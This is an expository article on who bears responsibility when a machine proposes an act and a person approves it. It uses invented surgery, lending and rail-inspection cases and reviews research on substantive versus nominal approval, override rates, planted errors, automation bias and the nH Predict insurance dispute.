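# Who is responsible when a machine initiates an act and a person approves it: surgery, credit and infrastructure inspection

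## How a machine's proposal becomes an authorised act

In many workplaces a machine now proposes or starts an act and a person approves it. Planning software works out where a surgeon should cut, a scoring model marks a loan application for refusal, and sensors on a measuring train detect a damaged rail. A machine-initiated act is one whose content and timing a machine, not the person who approves it, first proposes or starts. The authorisation, or approval, is the human step without which the act is not supposed to take effect, and the approver is the person who gives it. The deployer is the organisation (a hospital, a lender, a railway) that puts the system to use and sets the approver's working conditions. The maker is the organisation that designs or supplies the machine or the score.

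A composite workflow combines machine and human steps to produce one act. If the act does harm, the machine that devised it cannot be held responsible, and the person who signed approved something they did not devise. The approval may also be nominal, meaning that the signature is only a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve the results, and should not be used to deflect accountability for them.

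### Five steps, three cases

A composite workflow runs through initiation, presentation, authorisation, execution and record. The three cases below are invented.

| Step | Knee operation | Loan application | Railway track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Software turns a scan into a plan: the angle and depth of each bone cut | A model scores an application at 512, below the lender's cut-off of 540, and drafts a refusal | Sensors on a measuring train detect a suspected crack, and software proposes a repair within seven days |
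| Presentation | The surgeon sees a model of the knee with the planned cuts | The loan officer sees the score, the main reasons for it and the draft letter | The inspector sees the signal trace, a photograph and an estimate of the crack's depth |
| Authorisation | The surgeon confirms the plan | The officer signs the refusal | The inspector confirms the defect and the repair date |
| Execution | A robotic arm guides the saw | The lender's system sends the letter | A crew replaces the rail |
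| Record | The system stores the plan, the surgeon's name and the time | The file keeps the score, the letter and the signature | The defect register keeps the finding and the inspector's confirmation |

The loan case shows why the definition is based on the act rather than the whole transaction. The applicant started the transaction by asking for a loan, but the model was the first to propose a refusal.

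The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that before a system presents a recommendation, it has already decided which data matter and drawn inferences from them. A surgeon looking at a finished plan sees the result of a series of smaller choices, such as which points on the bone the software used as landmarks, and approves them all by confirming the plan.

Contracts often ignore these divisions. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examines the terms of service of AI tools that write and change software, and finds that the terms treat a tool's actions as the user's own, however much the tool did alone. The paper proposes assigning responsibility separately for initiating an action, approving a plan and executing a change. Responsibility would then be allocated during ordinary work, so nobody would have to reconstruct it after a failure.

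### When the person comes in

The table puts a human decision before every act, but other arrangements are possible. Under supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A person can also set limits in advance ("refuse automatically below 400") and let the machine act alone within them. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) collect the usual labels in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*: a human "in the loop" takes an active part in the machine's operation, a human "on the loop" supervises and intervenes when necessary, and a human "in command" determines what the machine does at a high level. Setting limits in advance comes closest to being "in command".

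The arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does not respond. If a surgeon must approve each plan, the saw stays still until the surgeon does so, whereas a supervised machine carries on unless the supervisor stops it. When limits are set in advance, people make their decision before the machine encounters the particular patient, applicant or rail. One operation can combine all three arrangements, as when the surgeon confirms the plan, keeps a foot on a pedal that stops the saw, and relies on a preset boundary that the saw cannot cross.

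The power to stop a machine is useful only if the person holding it has time to act. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who drew on the accident report, the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, first predicted a collision at 1.5 seconds, and warned the employee, who had been looking down, at 0.2 seconds.

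The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, sorts them into four levels, from assistance that cannot act without a user's confirmation to near-complete autonomy. At one level in between, users can override automatic decisions and compensate for them afterwards. That might be enough for a credit refusal letter, which a lender can withdraw, but not for surgery, where a cut into bone cannot be undone.

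Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank software agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities, since even a highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) ties the choice to risk, with more formal and robust oversight where people's rights are at high risk and lighter forms elsewhere. A deployer that replaces approval with supervision has therefore made a decision that it can be asked to justify.

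### How much the person's answer can change

People who approve an act at the same point in the process can differ in how far they can affect its content. Chiodo and colleagues measure this influence using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. This is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, in this case the person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. An option only to stop the program does not count, because a stopped program produces no output.

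They distinguish three set-ups. In *trivial monitoring* the person answers no real question and can only let the program finish or halt it. In an *endpoint action* the person answers exactly one question, at the end, and that answer is the result. In an *involved interaction* the person answers more than one question, with no limit fixed beforehand, and the program uses each answer in further computation. (In the theory's terms, these correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.) Their example is a route planner. It may offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or a choice between the fastest and the most economical. Or it may prompt the driver to say whom they want to visit and when, and end by suggesting the train.

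Under this scheme, a surgeon who can only confirm or cancel a single cutting plan is a trivial monitor. If she chooses among three plans, she performs an endpoint action. If she tilts one cut, sees the software recalculate the fit and adjusts again, the interaction is involved. "Trivial" describes only her influence on the plan's content. Cancelling a plan can still prevent damage to the patient's knee, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that a gatekeeper who can only say no may play a crucial safety role.

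The loan officer is a harder case because two officers with identical screens can hold different powers, depending on what happens when they decline to sign. If declining merely sends the file back, the officer can only halt the process. If declining means that the applicant gets the loan, the officer is choosing between two different outcomes, which makes the question a real one under the definition.

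The formal class does not determine what a person can manage, either. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are computationally equivalent to a single choice at the end among 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, options, but a person can answer twenty questions and cannot survey a million options. It is also hard to check from outside which set-up a deployer runs, since a program can display an important question to the approver and then discard the answer.

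Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction wherever the stakes are high, because it gives the person more chances to bring in knowledge and catch errors. But each human answer changes what the machine does next, and each machine response changes how the person sees the problem, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a fault, even with a full log. They call this trade-off unavoidable. They argue from how the computation branches, not from a count of real investigations, and their argument seems strongest for long, open-ended exchanges. The contributions should be easier to separate when the exchange consists of, for example, three recorded adjustments to a cutting angle.

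### Who can permit, approve, veto and execute

An approver's signature may also be less necessary than it looks. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) separates powers that the everyday word "authorised" does not distinguish. The paper uses "approval" for the approver's act described above and "authorization" to mean that a rule allows the request. "Permission" is a less misleading word for the second.

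In the loan case, the lender's credit policy gives permission because it allows refusals below 540. The officer approves this particular refusal. A compliance department that can hold back the letter has a veto. Execution authority differs from these three because it depends on what a group of parties can bring about, not on anyone's job title. A group *X* has execution authority over an act *a* if its members can make *a* happen without a decision from anyone outside *X*. The group is minimal if no smaller group within it could do the same.

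In the loan case, if the letter goes out only once the officer has signed, the minimal group consists of the officer and whoever controls the scoring and mailing system. If the system instead sends every refusal that has lain unsigned for 48 hours, the minimal group is just whoever controls the system. The officer's name may still appear on most of the letters, but the officer can at most veto a refusal within those 48 hours.

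Counting signatures can mislead in the same way. Wu and colleagues give the example of a payment that needs two of three approvers. If a single department can reset the credentials of all three, the approvers count as one party, because that department could supply both signatures. A veto blocks only the route it sits on. An officer who declines to sign a refusal has not prevented it if a manager can pass the file to a colleague. Wu and colleagues also treat control over the record as a separate power, since whoever executes an act may also be able to suppress contrary accounts of it.

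Their paper is a preprint by employees of a security company and has not been peer reviewed. Its cases are constructed models, and it offers no evidence on how often approvals are dispensable. The definitions do not depend on such evidence, and an investigator can use them to ask whether the act could have happened without this person's approval.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Knowing who held which power is not enough to establish who is responsible. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes the authority to authorise an action from moral, managerial, professional and legal responsibility. It treats accountability as a matter of who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. Answerability is the duty to give such an account to someone entitled to ask for it.

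The word "responsible" is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with the story of a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to a duty, and the second to something closer to a cause or a fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's classification to automated systems and distinguishes four senses.

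Someone is *causally* responsible for a harm if they are one of its causes, even if not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the person's contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm. *Role* responsibility consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. Such a duty is reasonable only if, among other things, its holder can perform it and it does not conflict with their other duties.

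To be *morally* responsible, in the sense of being blameworthy, a person must also have been a cause of the harm, been able to act otherwise, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of the care owed to others. *Legal liability* is the duty to compensate for the harm or to bear a penalty, and its conditions vary with the branch of law. In common-law negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that this harm lay within the scope of the duty.

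Porter and colleagues argue that a machine can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot bear duties, blame or liability, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

The cracked rail shows how different senses of responsibility can apply to different parties. Suppose a sensor has drifted out of adjustment and measures a nine-millimetre crack as two millimetres. The inspector studies everything on the screen, finds nothing wrong and approves a repair within seven days. On the third day a train derails. The sensor is a cause of the accident. The inspector's role carried the duty to judge the finding, and the inspector did so as well as the data allowed. A maintenance manager is to blame, having read a warning that the sensor needed recalibrating and kept it in service to save a night's work. The railway company pays the injured passengers, because the law can hold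 an employer liable for the wrongs of its employees.

The separation is imperfect, because the manager must also be among the causes to be blamed at all, and may be personally liable too. The company's position looks like an exception, since Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, whereas Ryan et al. (2024) observe in *What's my role?* that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two claims are consistent if the causal condition applies to the employee whose wrong the law attributes to the employer. The inspector would share the blame if the signal trace had shown the deeper crack and the inspector had confirmed the finding without opening the trace, provided that the railway had left time to look.

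## What makes an approval substantive or nominal

An approval is substantive when the person giving it has the information, competence, time and power to refuse, and uses them on the case at hand. If any of these is missing, the approval is nominal. Responsibility depends on which one is missing, because the deployer controls most of them and the approver controls few. An inspector who confirms a crack without opening the signal trace has given a nominal approval. So has an inspector who looks for the trace and finds that the software does not display it, but in that case the fault lies with whoever chose the software.

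### Two lists of conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call a person's oversight of a system effective if the person can reliably reduce the system's risks. They name four conditions for this. The person has *causal power* if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and *epistemic access* if they know enough about their situation, including what they could do and what the results would be. They have *self-control* if they can decide on any course open to them and carry it through, and *fitting intentions* if they want to do the job properly. All four conditions come in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough in the circumstances.

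On this account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective if they also have fitting intentions. An approval can therefore be substantive without being good. Suppose a loan officer dislikes applicants from a certain district, studies a file thoroughly and signs a refusal that the file does not justify. The officer is useless as a safeguard, but the approval is substantive and the officer must answer for it.

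The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control, which concerns the person's own state, with "agency", which concerns their standing in the organisation. Someone lacks self-control if they are severely short of sleep, or if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore connects it with stimulating tasks and autonomy at work. Operators have agency, in the EDPS's sense, only if they need not fear consequences from their employer when they override the system. The EDPS also lists time, expertise and decent working conditions as separate requirements, and addresses most of them to the organisation. Sterz and colleagues instead treat time and expertise as influences that make the four conditions easier or harder to meet.

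The six conditions of a substantive approval divide the matter more finely than either list does.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Part of epistemic access | A condition |
| Competence | Outside the definition, but helps a person meet it | A separate requirement |
| Time | An influence on epistemic access and causal power | A duty of the organisation |
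| A real alternative | Part of causal power | A condition |
| Refusal without penalty | Not a condition | Necessary for agency |
| Actual use on the case | Partly covered by epistemic access and self-control | Part of "active involvement" |

### One condition missing at a time

Each of the following invented cases lacks one condition and meets the other five.

A surgeon who has done hundreds of knee operations has half an hour to study a cutting plan, may change or reject it, and goes through it cut by cut. But the patient moved during the scan, and the planning software did not import the scanner's warning about image quality. The surgeon's *access to the evidence* is limited to the plan, which shows a smooth and convincing knee. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* calls this kind of loss "qualification attrition": doubts and assumptions drop out as an analysis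 passes from stage to stage, even if every stage is done competently. This leaves a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds that a sound decision needs and those that the approver can still see, understand and challenge. Supplying more material does not necessarily close the gap, since a long report can bury a decisive caveat that a one-page summary might preserve. The paper offers a theory without measurements, but a deployer can apply the idea by tracing one warning from the sensor to the approver's screen.

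A loan officer in her second week may have the complete file and a free hour but lack the *competence* to see that the model has treated a fisherman's three winter months as a typical quarter of his income. An experienced officer would notice at once. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because a competent person is roughly one who knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. Listing competence separately is still useful, because missing evidence calls for a better screen, while missing competence calls for training or another approver. Even a surgeon with twenty years' experience may not know where the planning software tends to go wrong, which is why the EDPS wants training to include examples of the system's failures and instructions for dealing with the common ones.

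An experienced inspector lacks *time* if reading a signal trace takes four minutes and the shift allows only one. The time needed depends on the question. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence. In extreme cases, such as the Uber crash, a shortage of time also removes the power to act.

Now suppose the inspector does read the trace, concludes a repair within seven days is too late, and selects "disagree". The scheduling program ignores that field and books the crew for day seven, so the inspector has no *real alternative*. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option", and their other example is a stop button that does not work. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

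Some menus offer an alternative, but one that is out of proportion to the problem. Suppose an inspector can choose only between "repair within seven days" and "close the line", but believes the defect should be repaired within two days and doesn't warrant closure. Approving the seven-day repair shows that the inspector preferred it to closing the line, but not that the inspector judged it safe. People seem to notice when they lack a choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

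*Refusal without penalty* is missing when a loan officer has the file, the training, the time and a working "grant" button, but the branch manager ranks officers each month by how often they agree with the model, and those at the bottom lose their bonus. This officer still has causal power by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, because the officer can overrule the model at the risk of losing the bonus. That is a good reason to follow the EDPS and treat freedom from penalty as a separate condition.

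The EDPS describes a case from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, so several conditions for substantive approval were missing at once.

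Small burdens can work as penalties too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may accept an output they doubt because they expect to have trouble explaining the refusal. Dropping the report is a poor remedy, since answerability depends on reasons. A deployer could instead ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances too, so that agreeing also takes effort. The condition rules out penalties for refusing as such, but an employer may still act against someone who refuses without looking.

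*Actual use* is missing when a surgeon has everything she needs but presses "confirm" while dictating a letter about another patient. Read literally, the definition of epistemic access would excuse her from moral responsibility, because it requires knowledge she does not have. Separating access from use avoids that result, because the hospital gave her access and she did not use it.

Even so, the approver is not always solely responsible for failing to look. Sterz and colleagues note that people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system has long been reliable. Psychologists call this habit "learned carelessness", and experiments on reviewers have examined it. Employers can also encourage inattention. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed notices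 without properly reviewing them. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to intervene in theory, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Outsiders can rarely observe these conditions, so they tend to look at the override rate, the share of machine proposals that approvers reject or change. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercised independent judgement. The figure alone cannot show whether they did, because officers who made no mistakes would also agree with the system 95% of the time if it were wrong in 5% of cases.

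Two reviewers can reject proposals at the same rate but catch very different numbers of errors. In an invented example, a machine makes 1,000 proposals a day, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 20 proposals, 15 of them wrong. Reviewer B rejects 20 at random and, because 2% of all proposals are wrong, catches an average of 0.4 wrong ones.

| Per day, on average | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
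| Wrong proposals rejected | 15 | 0.4 |
| Right proposals rejected | 5 | 19.6 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 5 | 19.6 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 0.5% | 2% |

A's review cuts the share of wrong acts to about a quarter of what it would be without review. B's review doesn't change that share, and it holds up 19.6 correct proposals a day. A perfect reviewer, who rejected all 20 wrong proposals and nothing else, would also have an override rate of 2%.

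The reason is that the rate combines three separate quantities. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The override rate *r* is then

*r* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

For A, *h* is 0.75 and *f* is about 0.005. For B, both are 0.02. An auditor who knows only *r* cannot calculate *h*, the quantity that matters for safety.

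The equation does put an upper limit on *h*. Mistaken rejections can only add to the override rate, so *h* cannot exceed *r* divided by *p*. If independent checks show that the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the override rate is 0.5%, the reviewer catches at most a quarter of the errors. If the machine is sometimes wrong and nobody ever overrides it, the reviewer catches none. A low override rate is therefore evidence of weak review when the auditor also has a separate estimate of the machine's errors, which the deployer has to obtain.

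The time available is easier to check. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, which leaves 28.8 seconds for each of 1,000 cases if the reviewer takes no breaks. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can complete 120 a day, and the deployer needs nine reviewers for all 1,000. A low average does not prove that every approval is nominal, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 950 plain cases has nearly six and a half minutes for each of the remaining 50. That works only if ten seconds are enough to recognise a doubtful case. Sterz and colleagues mention software that selects the outputs a person should review. This would leave more time for each selected case, but no one would review the errors that the software missed.

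### Planting errors

A deployer can measure the catch rate directly by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong into the ordinary flow. If it plants 40 over a month, reviewer A will catch about 30 and reviewer B will catch 0.8 on average. That difference is large enough to tell them apart after one month.

The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a technique from airport-style X-ray screening that inserts pictures of fictitious threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells operators whether they spotted or missed one. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep operators alert, alongside other "awareness checkpoints" such as short questions about the state of the system. The results can also be used to measure how often operators catch a threat, which can't be determined from the override rate alone.

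The planted cases have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because an obvious error, such as a negative age on a credit application, would test very little. The deployer must also withdraw each planted proposal before it takes effect, so that no real applicant receives a false refusal and no crew digs up a sound rail. The deployer should read the catch rate together with the override rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. At an override rate of 2%, blanket rejection cannot explain a high catch rate.

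A poor score on planted errors shows that review is failing, but not why. The deployer can investigate by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers catch far more of the errors when they have ten minutes for each case, they were short of time. If they point out the errors in a confidential exercise but approve them at work, they probably fear the consequences of withholding approval. Planted errors measure how someone reviews over weeks, so a reviewer who catches 75% of them may still have signed a particular refusal without reading it.

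### Pressure to agree: nH Predict

In a documented case from American health insurance, an employer set targets for agreement with a machine. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, and private insurers offer a publicly funded alternative, Medicare Advantage. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, investigated naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for such insurers and has belonged to one of them, UnitedHealth Group, since 2020. Its tool nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients.

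According to Ross and Herman, the estimate started the coverage review and set its deadline, which makes ending payment a machine-initiated act. A case manager collected the medical records, ran the tool, and either pressed for more days or recommended a refusal. A physician employed as a medical reviewer made the final decision.

According to internal documents, the company's target for case managers in 2022 was to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days that the tool projected. In 2023 the target was less than 1%. The company applied the target to the total, so if the tool projected 100 days for ten patients combined, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101. No single patient's projected date was binding, but a case manager who obtained five extra days for one patient had to save four among the other nine.

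Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork, which she attributed to her caseload. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and in one recent week had 40, said it was impossible to handle them all properly. Other former employees said that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. On these accounts, the case managers had professional training, direct contact with patients and a formal way to request more days, but they could not use it without risking their jobs, and some lacked time.

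In 2021 staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that was true, the person with the final say was not using the evidence. However, this is one remark about one physician, and naviHealth said it was unaware of the complaint and trains its physicians to read every document.

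UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool, or gives employees incentives to use it, to deny care. It said medical directors make adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several performance measures, was derived from company-wide data and was never applied to an individual patient's care. Another spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

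The reply confirms that the target existed but disputes its effect. It also defends the physicians' decisions, although the target applied to the case managers who prepared the files. Even if both accounts are true, physicians would have been deciding on files prepared by people with a reason to agree with the tool. The target is documented, but the evidence of how it affected decisions in 2023 comes largely from a few current and former employees, most of them anonymous. Figures on agreement would not resolve the dispute or show that the tool was right, because stays within 1% of its estimates might mean either that it was accurate or that employees were afraid to depart from it.

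On 14 November 2023, the day STAT published the targets, patients and relatives sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the companies deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion to depart from the prediction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) granted the insurer's motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part, but made no finding on that allegation. In a letter to the judge, the insurer's lawyer, Pappas (2025), described the remaining claims as breach of contract and breach of an implied covenant, a duty the law reads into a contract.

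The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* quotes the judge's reason for letting these claims proceed: the court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents. The case may therefore be decided on what the policies promised, without settling how free the staff were to disagree. More evidence on that freedom may still emerge. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that a magistrate judge has ordered the insurer to hand over a broad range of documents on its AI-driven claims processes.

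## How people review what a machine proposes

Reviewers often accept a machine's wrong proposals even when no employer presses them to agree. Aviation researchers first described this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of *commission*, such as when a loan officer signs an unjustified refusal because the model proposed it, and errors of *omission*, such as when an inspector misses a cracked rail because the measuring train reported nothing.

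*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) traces both terms to Mosier and colleagues, and defines a commission error more narrowly, as giving up a correct judgement for a wrong automated cue. The narrower definition is useful because a loan officer who signs a bad refusal might have refused the loan anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes how to isolate the machine's influence by recording a person's first judgement, then counting the cases in which the machine's wrong output overturned a correct one. This method can't detect omissions, which appear only if an experiment includes problems the machine doesn't flag.

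People can also trust a machine too little. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the AI even when its estimate was 95%, and when it was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

### Why attention falls as the machine improves

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves a person to watch for rare failures, which people do badly over long periods. When a failure comes, the person has to take over with skills that have faded for lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the point about practice to AI, arguing that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work it now does for them.

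Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained both complacency and automation bias by how people distribute their attention. Attention is limited, so watching one thing closely means neglecting another. On this view, learned carelessness may be a sensible choice, given a reviewer's other tasks.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that it may become harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a thorough check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and always reveals an error if there is one, and that the employer pays only for errors found. Checking is then worth the reviewer's effort only if the reward for each error exceeds $50 when one proposal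 in 50 is wrong, or $1,000 when one in 1,000 is wrong. The employer could pay for each check instead, but would then need to know that the reviewer had made it.

### Fewer options: the drone experiment

*Don't blame me* tested what happens when a machine narrows the choices of the person overseeing it. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the data of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone, with readings such as wind speed, altitude and battery level. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into bad weather, a technical fault or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the participant saw six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. They had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

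One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had a failure to judge. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

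People with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than each of the other groups, and felt less responsible for the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, makes clear that the design itself produced the gain in accuracy. In the nine scored videos, the one selectable action was always the right one, so these participants could fail only by rejecting it or letting the time run out. The experiment therefore does not show how people would have performed if the AI had greyed out the right action and left a wrong one.

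Participants rejected all the actions in less than 2% of decisions by either of the paper's counts, which are inconsistent. The figures by group are 22 rejections with one action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, for a total of 50. The discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions, which is the total without the four-action group. The 2,800 also seems to include the six excluded people, since 274 participants making ten decisions each would make 2,740. The low rejection rate is weak evidence of automation bias, because rejecting every action could not save the drone.

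*Give Me a Choice* also reports that people who had only one action available felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people who had two or six, though they were no less motivated. The difference in autonomy grew over the rounds. Among participants with at least two actions, each additional point on the autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. It is unclear whether feeling autonomous improved their decisions, since they may have felt more autonomous because they kept saving the drone.

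The participants were lay people and no one could get hurt. The questionnaire measured how responsible they felt, which does not settle whether a constrained approver deserves blame, and it had no questions about the organisation that deploys the drone. The paper is also inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract reports that participants' judgements of this did not vary between groups, but its results show a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

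Two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, which may be the most useful finding for a deployer. But *Don't blame me* warns that designers might exploit this by adding a worthless second option to make approvers feel responsible for a decision they cannot really influence.

### When the machine gives reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers catch more errors when the machine explains what it proposes. The study involved 228 people at MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. Seventy-two were staff, judges or affiliates of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. They screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care, with 2.5 minutes for each, and made 3,002 decisions.

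Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or the same recommendation with reasons. Three of the five criteria were objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to send to an outside reviewer.

| Share of decisions that agreed with the AI | No AI shown | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
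|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended a pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended a fail on objective criteria | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| AI recommended a fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation alone. Adding reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, where a reviewer has no fact to check. The overall effect of AI advice on pass rates was similar for experts and non-experts. GPT-4 generated the reasons as plausible text together with the recommendation, not as a record of how it had reached its result.

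Higher agreement is not necessarily harmful, because the advice may be good. The early paper reports that people given bare recommendations chose better proposals, as rated by outside judges, than people who were also given reasons or people who worked without AI. The abstract of a later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), states that both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners and that reasons did not improve results further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not. In all three accounts, adding reasons did not improve decisions beyond what bare recommendations achieved, but the accounts differ on whether explained advice was better than none.

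Wright also reports that the reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. The extra mistakes were mainly rejections of proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. The AI was strict partly because the researchers had required a confidence score of 75% on every criterion so that it would reject more than half of the proposals. They call that threshold somewhat arbitrary. A lender that sets a cut-off score for refusals makes a similar choice, and its officers may come to treat the result as a judgement about the applicant.

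Other experiments also provide little evidence that explanations are a general safeguard. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were and found no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Its exploratory analyses suggest that more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features had influenced the advice, and 70.9% when they saw the outcomes the system predicted.

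### Loan officers who would rather not know

An explanation cannot help if the approver avoids reading it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real requests for $10,000, using an AI's predictions of who would default. They could see an explanation of why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might reveal that race or gender had influenced the rating. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that participants often chose to skip the explanation, and were most likely to do so when their bonus depended on repayment.

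These participants in Chan's experiment had access to the evidence and did not use it. Automation bias usually comes from inattention or excessive trust, but some of them seem to have had a motive for remaining ignorant. The employer's bonus scheme strengthened that motive. A lender that pays loan officers according to repayment gives them more reason to avoid the explanations it relies on to expose discrimination.

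### Clinicians and wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

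| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
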